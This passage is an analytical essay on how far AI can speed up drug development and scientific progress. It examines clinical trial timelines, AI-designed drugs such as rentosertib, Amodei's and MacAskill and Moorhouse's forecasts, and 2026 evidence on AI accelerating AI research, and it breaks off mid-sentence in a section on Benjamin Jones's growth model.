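Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein that they believe drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, alter it until it seems safe and potent enough, and test it in cells and animals. In Phase I, the first trial in people, a small group takes the drug, mainly to check its safety. In Phase II, patients with the disease take it, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works. Phase III repeats the test in a much larger group. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the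 drug.

According to OpenAI, the whole path to a new medicine takes 12 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. The FDA's review takes only about 10 months, down from more than two years in 1992. Clinical development has recently slowed, from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, attributes this to longer gaps between trials and to longer trials, partly caused by slower patient enrolment.

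Most drugs fail in clinical trials. About half pass Phase I, according to ProMarket. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives an average pass rate of 29% for Phase II, and Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives about 58% for Phase III. At these rates, of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, about 500 reach Phase II, 145 reach Phase III and 84 pass it. OpenAI puts the approval rate at 7.9%, or 79 of the 1,000.

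Failed projects add to the cost of each successful drug. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the average cost of the three phases for cancer drugs at $671 million, including failed projects and the cost of tying up money. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market.

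AI mainly shortens the stages before Phase I. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule to develop, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. During trials, software can draft documents, choose hospitals and find suitable patients, which could save a lot of recruitment time. But if a trial has to show that a drug prevents decline over a year, each patient must take it for a year.

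If discovery takes 4 of the 12 years and AI makes it instant, development still takes 8 years, so the drug arrives only 1.5 times as fast. Making discovery ten times faster would give nearly the same total, 8.4 years. If development takes 10 years, as it did in 2025, instant discovery cuts the total from 14 years to 10, which is 1.4 times as fast.

Faster discovery could increase the number of new drugs more than it shortens the wait for them. If laboratories produced ten times as many equally good candidates, and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many drugs would eventually arrive each year. But the first of the extra drugs would still be eight years away.

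### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of what AI can do in medicine, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

One program ranked possible targets using published papers, patents and measurements from scarred tissue. It placed TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring and inflammation, first in its class. A second program generated molecules to block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work from finding the target to choosing the molecule took about 18 months, and that 78 healthy people took part in a Phase I trial.

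*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the drug's first trial in patients, a Phase IIa trial, which is a small early version of Phase II. In China, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, in groups of 17 or 18. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the results for forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those who took the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

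The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising but uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range of about −10 to 250 millilitres, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that the drug had no effect. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and Xu and colleagues judged the drug safe and well tolerated. However, 7 of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with 3 of the 17 on placebo.

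In July 2026 Insilico began a Phase III trial comparing the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its results can't arrive before the second half of 2027, because the last patient to enrol must complete a year. This trial alone will probably take about as long as finding the target and designing the drug combined.

### Success rates by phase

AI-derived drugs have done well in Phase I trials. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 molecules had passed Phase I by the end of 2023. This is unlikely to be luck, since even with a true success rate of 65%, the top of the usual range, a result that good would occur only about once in 75 times. A newer figure from Roland is lower, at 75% over the latest three years for small companies using AI, but still well above the rate for similar companies that don't.

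The advantage shrinks or disappears in Phase II. The usual estimate of the Phase II success rate for AI-derived drugs is 40%. That is higher than the industry average of 29% reported by BioSpace, but *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average at about 40% too. BioSpace's comparison also uses only about ten trials. Even if the true success rate were 29%, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least four successes in ten trials. Roland's newer data show no difference in Phase II, and too few AI-derived drugs have completed Phase III to calculate a rate.

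*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule itself, and AI is good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties. Phase II also tests the theory that acting on the molecule's target will help patients, and AI hasn't yet made such theories more reliable. Even the Phase I advantage may come partly from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI projects involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

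Raising Phase I success from 50% to 75%, with the other rates unchanged, would increase approvals from 79 to about 119 per 1,000 drugs. Phase II has more room for improvement. *AI in Drug Discovery* illustrates the problem with REC-994, a drug for which Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy.

No AI-discovered drug had received FDA approval by December 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because a drug that entered trials in 2020 and took the usual time would not reach the market until about 2030.

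### Eroom's law

Drug companies' costs have risen even as their discovery tools improved. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubles every nine years, which is a 32-fold increase over 45 years. This pattern is called Eroom's law, Moore spelled backwards. Research productivity in chips fell at a similar rate, halving about every ten years, although progress there was measured in percentage improvements rather than approved drugs.

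Past success is part of the cause, because a new drug often has to improve on the existing ones, and the better they are, the smaller the improvement is likely to be. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so halving the new drug's advantage quadruples the number of patients needed. Companies also spend more than they used to on recruiting patients, monitoring them and administering trials.

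Costs rose even though chemists gained computer-aided design and machines that screen large numbers of molecules. Perhaps costs would have risen even faster without these tools, or perhaps the tools sped up a step that wasn't holding drug development back. AI-derived drugs have done better in Phase I but not clearly better in Phase II, which fits the second explanation.

The industry's recent record is better than Eroom's law might suggest, but it looks more like a plateau than a recovery. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025 and 388 over five years, and should launch 70 to 80 a year for the next five. But 30 of the 79 launched only in China, the average gap between trials grew by three months, and an earlier improvement in the productivity of clinical development did not last.

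### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a much more optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" is built. By this he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and able to direct laboratory experiments. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, so it is too soon to judge the forecast.

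Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that together these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

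The CRISPR example is good evidence that cleverness can be scarce. But hindsight makes the missed opportunity look more obvious than it was, because bacteria have many other odd features that never became useful tools. A machine reading the literature in 1990 would have needed a way to distinguish CRISPR from those features, which might have taken many experiments. The same people may also succeed repeatedly because success brings them money and good students.

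Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints (such as the legal requirements for trials), and the laws of physics. Experiments on cells and animals can only go so fast, and many depend on the results of earlier ones. He is therefore very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. But he expects AI to find ways round some of the limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

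For new medicines, the forecast depends heavily on how long trials take. If development takes eight years, a drug discovered more than two years into a ten-year period will arrive after the period ends. Amodei thinks development could take about one year, which would leave time for several attempts. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

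Teslo, who works on clinical trial reform, replies that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 84% of their Phase III trials succeed. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Trials must run until enough patients have broken a bone, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

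Amodei is right that much better drugs could have much faster trials. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a bone within three years, and a drug reduces this to 2%. A trial needs about 10,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug reduces the rate to 0.3%, about 900 people are enough. Or the company could enrol 10,000 and have its answer in a few months, provided the drug worked immediately. But as Teslo argues, a drug that is merely more certain to achieve the smaller reduction still needs the large trial. Even the better drug would need years of follow-up to reveal slow side effects.

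### Derek Lowe's objections

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a widely read blog about drug discovery, has doubts about an earlier stage. In an interview a few months before Amodei's essay, BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), he said that AI is weakest at the problems the industry most needs to solve, and named two: choosing targets and predicting which drugs will be toxic to people. His other main objection, quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI, is that the industry has "piles and piles of data" but doesn't know how to clean and categorize it.

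Amodei's essay contains a reply to the second objection. He describes AI as a virtual biologist that designs and runs new experiments, so it wouldn't have to rely on old records. This reply works well for cells in a dish but less well for side effects in people, because the new data would have to come from human trials.

The trial results partly support Lowe. The lack of a clear improvement in Phase II is what he would expect if AI is poor at choosing targets. The good Phase I results suggest that AI may be better at avoiding toxicity than he thought, although a short trial in a few dozen healthy people can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Lowe told Cambridge Healthtech Institute's *PEGS-The Chain Episode 77* that he likes AI and sounds negative only in comparison with the hype.

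Amodei has since acknowledged that AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", Transformer reports. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug company, was still doing preclinical work on its cancer drugs in February 2026 and hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026).

### The validation bottleneck

If machines can produce hypotheses at almost no cost, discovery will be limited by how fast laboratories and clinics can test them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that automating ideas without adding capacity to test them will merely shift the backlog. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and often give only part of the answer.

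Extra hypotheses are useful only if there is a way to tell which ones are worth testing. Suppose 1% of a machine's hypotheses are true and a laboratory can test 100 a year. If the laboratory picks them at random, it will find about one true hypothesis a year, whether the machine produces a thousand or a million. If a program screens them first, keeping 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, about 7.5% of the remaining hypotheses are true, and the same laboratory finds seven or eight a year.

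This kind of screening has the best evidence behind it. In *Sources & Evidence*, deepphenotype cites a 2024 study that found drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked their target to the disease. A gene variant that people are born with is a natural experiment, because it shows what happens when the target works differently for a lifetime. AI could help find more of these links, but a company gains less if its rivals already choose their targets this way.

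Running more trials in parallel would produce more answers each year, but it would not speed up a series of trials in which each design depends on the last result. It also requires more volunteers, who are already hard to recruit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that personalized medicine could make recruitment harder by dividing patients into ever smaller groups, each of which needs its own trial.

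Some of the waiting has nothing to do with biology, and reform could reduce it. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Teslo says sites there start treating patients in about half the time it takes in the United States, although her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

Robots can reduce the backlog of laboratory experiments, as Eve did with yeast, but many experiments are still too delicate for them. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, told Transformer that industrial robots struggle with biological research because it requires constant small adjustments. Handling a wriggling mouse is much harder than moving a plate of yeast. Robots also don't shorten the part of a trial when patients take the drug and doctors wait to see its effects.

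Simulation could in principle avoid the wait altogether. Amodei suggests in a 2026 essay that AI simulation may soon replace many slow and expensive clinical steps. Cremieux quotes the essay critically in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. Simulations already help chemists study how drugs bind to proteins. But a simulated patient is only as accurate as the biology programmed into it or learned from data, and nobody knows the rules of the human body as well as meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere. An AI system searching for good results may also select a drug that looks effective only because of an error in the simulation. For now, simulation is more useful for ruling out drug candidates than for approving them.

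Researchers can also avoid waiting by using old health records, which contain decades of follow-up, but the results can mislead because doctors choose who gets which drug. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the people who took it may die sooner than others even though it helped them. Researchers can adjust for known differences between patients, but a randomized trial also balances unknown ones.

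Surrogate measures are probably the most promising way to shorten trials. A surrogate changes early and predicts the outcome patients care about, as bone density does for fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that the FDA accepts surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

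A surrogate can also mislead. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, but patients taking them died at a higher rate. Researchers therefore have to check that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, which takes data from trials that measured both. Getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than a lack of scientific ability, so AI alone might not have made it much faster.

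Ageing is the hardest case, because researchers would have to follow people for decades to find out directly whether a drug gives them ten more years of healthy life. A blood test that predicted the result would make later trials far shorter, but to know whether they could trust it, researchers would first have to give people such a drug and follow them into old age.

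## The forecast of a century of progress in ten years

Amodei's forecast covers biology and medicine. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar forecast for science and technology as a whole. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. The ten years begin soon after parity, when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. In March 2025, they thought parity would probably come within 20 years and could come well within ten.

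The century of progress is an average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, so the forecast could come true even if new medicines took nearly as long to develop as they do now.

### How fast machine research effort grows

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of machine research effort by multiplying two rates. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Developers can therefore run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a low estimate because developers could also use the gains to make the models smarter.

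They describe machine effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, because 25-fold annual growth is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort. Comparing percentages makes the gap look larger than it is. At these rates, machine effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so machine effort doubles about 80 times as fast.

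The tenfold fall in cost is the less certain of the two rates. The main evidence is that processing a million tokens (pieces of words) with GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, while by early 2025 a model that scored better on a broad test cost about $0.04. But a cheaper model that matches an older one on a test may not match it at research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a rule of thumb that training efficiency must improve fourfold to halve the cost of running a model. By that rule, the tenfold yearly gain they estimate for training would cut running costs only about threefold a year, and machine effort would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

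The paper's cautious case for the decade after parity assumes much slower growth. Training runs stop getting bigger because there isn't enough electricity. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so machine effort grows 5-fold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. (The paper's table gives this figure, but ten billion-fold appears in one sentence of the text.) In the aggressive case, growth continues at 25-fold a year and reaches about 100 trillion-fold over the decade.

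### Why a century takes about 600 times the effort

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function with values from Bloom and colleagues' study of the American economy. They take λ = 3/4, to allow for duplicated work, and φ = −1.4, so each advance makes the next one considerably harder. When research effort grows at a steady 4% a year, A grows at

λ × 4% / (1 − φ) = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

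A century at that rate multiplies A by about 3.5. This growth in productivity is what "a century of progress" means in the forecast.

Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires A to grow ten times as fast. Because some research is duplicated, this takes about 21.5 times the effort (10^(1/0.75)). Discoveries then get harder ten times as quickly, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by a further 29 over the decade. By the end of the decade, effort has to be about 620 times its starting level (21.5 × 29).

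This calculation assumes that research effort jumps 21.5-fold at once. If effort grows smoothly, it must reach a higher level, because researchers who arrive in the ninth year have little time to contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it would need to grow about 100% a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation in continuous time gives about 120% a year, or 2,600-fold. Both figures are far smaller than the 10 million-fold growth in the cautious case.

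The requirement does not depend on φ, whose value economists dispute. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, an ordinary century also contains less progress, and the two effects cancel out. The requirement does depend on λ, falling from 620 to about 290 with no duplication (λ = 1) and rising to about 2,900 with heavy duplication (λ = 1/2).

Increasing research effort beyond the 620-fold needed for a century of progress adds surprisingly little. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a 10 million-fold increase would produce a little over 300 years of progress, which is about three times as much progress for 16,000 times as much effort. In the toy model from the first section, where researchers find 1% of the remaining facts each year, a century of progress would leave 37% of the findable facts undiscovered, and 300 years would leave 5%.

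### Allowing for experiments

So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort R into two parts:

R = C^γ · P^(1−γ)

C is cognitive labour, P is physical labour and equipment, and γ (gamma) determines how much cognitive labour contributes. MacAskill and Moorhouse set γ at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. If P doesn't grow, C^0.7 has to rise 620-fold, so C has to rise by 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800-fold. They calculate the rise slightly differently and then round up, multiplying their 1,000-fold requirement by ten to get 10,000-fold. That is still only a thousandth of the growth in the cautious case.

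But the answer is very sensitive to γ. If γ is 0.5, cognitive labour has to rise about 380,000-fold. If γ is 0.4, it has to rise almost 10 million-fold, which takes all the growth in the cautious case. If γ is 0.3, it has to rise 2 billion-fold, and only the aggressive case has enough growth.

A share of spending is weak evidence for the value of γ. The 70% includes people who work with their hands, such as the technician who supplied Adam's materials. It also dates from a time when thinking was expensive, so it may be a poor guide to how much additional thinking would help once it is almost free. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that cognitive labour isn't the same as human labour, but point out that AI could also take over some work that now counts as equipment costs.

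Holding P fixed is probably too pessimistic, since companies with brilliant untested ideas would have a strong incentive to build laboratories. With γ at 0.4, ten times as much physical capacity would cut the required growth in thinking from about 10 million-fold to about 300,000-fold. But the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. The growth models in the next section drop that assumption.

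### The inputs in late 2026

Computing power has grown faster than the forecast assumed. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because of newer chips. The comparable figure in the forecast is the 2.5-fold growth in computing, since the 25-fold growth in total machine effort also includes more efficient models. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, and one year of fast growth doesn't show that it will last a decade, but the forecast's cautious case needs only a doubling each year.

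Models have also improved faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, or how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that this horizon was doubling roughly every seven months, and that models might manage many month-long tasks within three to six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. If the 3.6-month doubling time holds, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in the second half of 2027.

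A time horizon doesn't measure research effort, though. Most of the tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR also tried tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own data, where the measures that showed faster progress were mostly in programming and mathematics.

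Pretraining loss shows a much more sudden change. During pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a text, before they teach it to answer questions or write programs. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

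METR's researchers then fitted two straight lines to the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The usual rules relating loss to the size of a training run would predict a slowdown.

The loss may have fallen faster for a more ordinary reason than automated research. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. According to gw, the company then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research all at once, and used computing power that had been sitting idle. At the old rate, two years of progress would lower the loss by about 0.04. It fell by about 0.12 in the roughly nine months after February, so the extra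 computing power would have to explain most of the drop. That is possible, especially if the old rate was low because pretraining had stalled.

Loss is a poor measure of research ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this matters for models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability still rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the broad indices of ability don't show the sudden break that OpenAI's loss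 does. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

### AI research as the first test

If automated research speeds up any field, it should speed up AI research first, because the experiments are computer programs, the results are often easy to score, and the researchers can use their own best models before anyone else. Better AI could also speed up the development of still better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

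Without more hardware, such a loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If one generation of machine researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement and the one after it even less, progress speeds up briefly and then fades. Past data suggest that software research usually meets the condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even, and their cautious case doesn't depend on one.

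The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR staff access to internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

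This speed-up is larger than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the prominent forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can check the acceleration better than its cause.

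A new training method, rather than automated research, may explain why Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The coding agents of the time were too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later. This would explain a single doubling well, but if Anthropic's rate of progress doubles again without a comparable new method, automated research will be the better explanation.

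If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better software and bigger training runs. Research speeds up only the software, so software has to improve about two to three times as fast for AI as a whole to improve twice as fast. Testing new software also takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4-fold to 9-fold. Cotra arrives at about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

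Her square root is close to what MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. With their λ of 0.75 and γ of 0.7, progress grows as cognitive labour to the power 0.525. The tenfold figure depends on this assumption, so it isn't evidence for the assumption. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain of about 12-fold, but people are bad at judging how much faster AI makes them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate.

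Counts of code are also misleading. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that code output can rise a lot while research output rises much less. If writing code takes almost no effort, a team can try far more ideas, including ones it would once have rejected at the planning stage, without finding good ones much more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's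 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true, because Kavukcuoglu was using the term broadly to mean AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems. People can steer nearly nine in ten code changes and still get a great deal of help from AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), agents already control part of the computing power used to develop new Gemini models, but that doesn't mean they run the research.

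The 88% figure is also a poor measure of how much work AI saves. Suppose machines make 12% of changes alone and halve the human work on the other 88%. Engineers would then need 44% of the time they used to, so each could complete about 2.3 times as many changes. If all research labour grew by the same factor, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast under Cotra's square-root relationship. If software accounts for half of all progress in AI, overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast, which would be hard to detect in an index based on a few models a year.

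AI may also have contributed a lot to DeepMind's progress without accelerating it. If AI research is getting harder, as chip research did, AI's help may have kept progress steady when the index would otherwise have slowed down.

Finally, the two statements may refer to different things. The October report was about ability, while the November interview was partly about how often the company released models. A laboratory can release models more often while improving each one less. Some of the help may also have come after October, although a few weeks is a short time for much to change.

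Self-improvement could still run into a shortage of computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but not the possibility that it will later. Such a shortage could undermine the cautious case, which assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing. Some improvements help large training runs a great deal but barely help small ones. If most progress is like this, it will slow down when the runs stop growing. In a later article, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure progress, but that they should publish the data to settle the question.

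### Are more copies the same as more researchers?

The weakest step in the forecast is the assumption that machine research effort grows in line with the number of AI copies running. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. That definition is reasonable, but the assumption about growth is an empirical claim, and they acknowledge in a footnote that there is room for disagreement about it.

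AlphaFold shows how such a forecast can go wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million years of one person's work, or 15 years of work for all of the world's roughly ten million researchers. Biology did not advance by anything like 15 years as a result. Hill and Stein's results imply that AlphaFold raised the number of papers about the proteins they studied by about 10%. AlphaFold did an enormous amount of one kind of work, predicting protein structures, but biologists still had to do the other kinds at their usual speed.

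MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that AlphaFold does only one thing, whereas the machines in their forecast can do almost all the thinking in research. After finishing one task, these machines would move on to whatever is now holding up the work, as human researchers do. This is a good reply, but it makes the forecast depend on how broad the machines' abilities are, so cheap copies of a narrower system don't count as researchers.

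The evidence from 2026 is weakest on breadth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave leading models the harder task of inventing a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and these abilities are improving quickly. Outside computing, scientists use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific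 research but not lab experiments*.

Copies of one model, even very capable ones, may duplicate each other's work more than people do. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument that about half of what looks like duplication in human research may have another cause, which is that newcomers tend to be less able than the people already there. Copies of a model don't get worse as their number grows, so λ could be closer to 1 for machines than for people.

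AI systems can think faster than people as well as work in larger numbers. Cotra points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done as one person, and that a tenfold gain in labour is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. A headcount may therefore underestimate what AI systems can do when the work is reasoning, but neither speed nor numbers will shorten a slow experiment.

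In one version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, extra researchers first take the tasks that are easy to share out, until almost everything left has to be done in sequence. Progress then grows with the logarithm of effort, so 10 million times the effort makes research only about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. Even if ideas never get harder to find, the average speedup over the ten years is about 7 times, which gives 70 years of progress instead of more than 300. They concede that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

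A less drastic assumption is that machines' contribution grows with the square root of the number of copies. A 10 million-fold increase in copies would then be equivalent to about a 3,200-fold increase in researchers. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, that would be enough for a century of progress in ten years if laboratories grew along with the amount of thinking, but not if they stayed as they are.

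## Growth models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Many economists doubt that research works this way. They describe the issue using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily people switch between two inputs when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory will use only about 5% more machine work per hour of human work.

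When σ is 1, as in that formula, more of one input can always make up for less of another. When it is above 1, people can do without an input. Below 1, every input is essential, and a shortage of one limits the total. Suppose thinking accounts for 70% of research spending, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, but σ is 0.5. If laboratories don't grow, they limit research effort so much that even an infinite amount of thinking raises it only 3.3-fold (1/0.3). Achieving a century of progress in ten years would take about a 620-fold increase.

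### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research group that divides a fixed budget among many tasks. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, γ (a different γ from the one in the previous section), on how productive the machines are for their price, and on how strongly the tasks depend on each other. Jones measures this dependence with θ (theta), which is another way of writing the elasticity, since σ = 1/(1 − θ). The growth rate of whatever the group wants to improve, such as crop yields or lifespans, is

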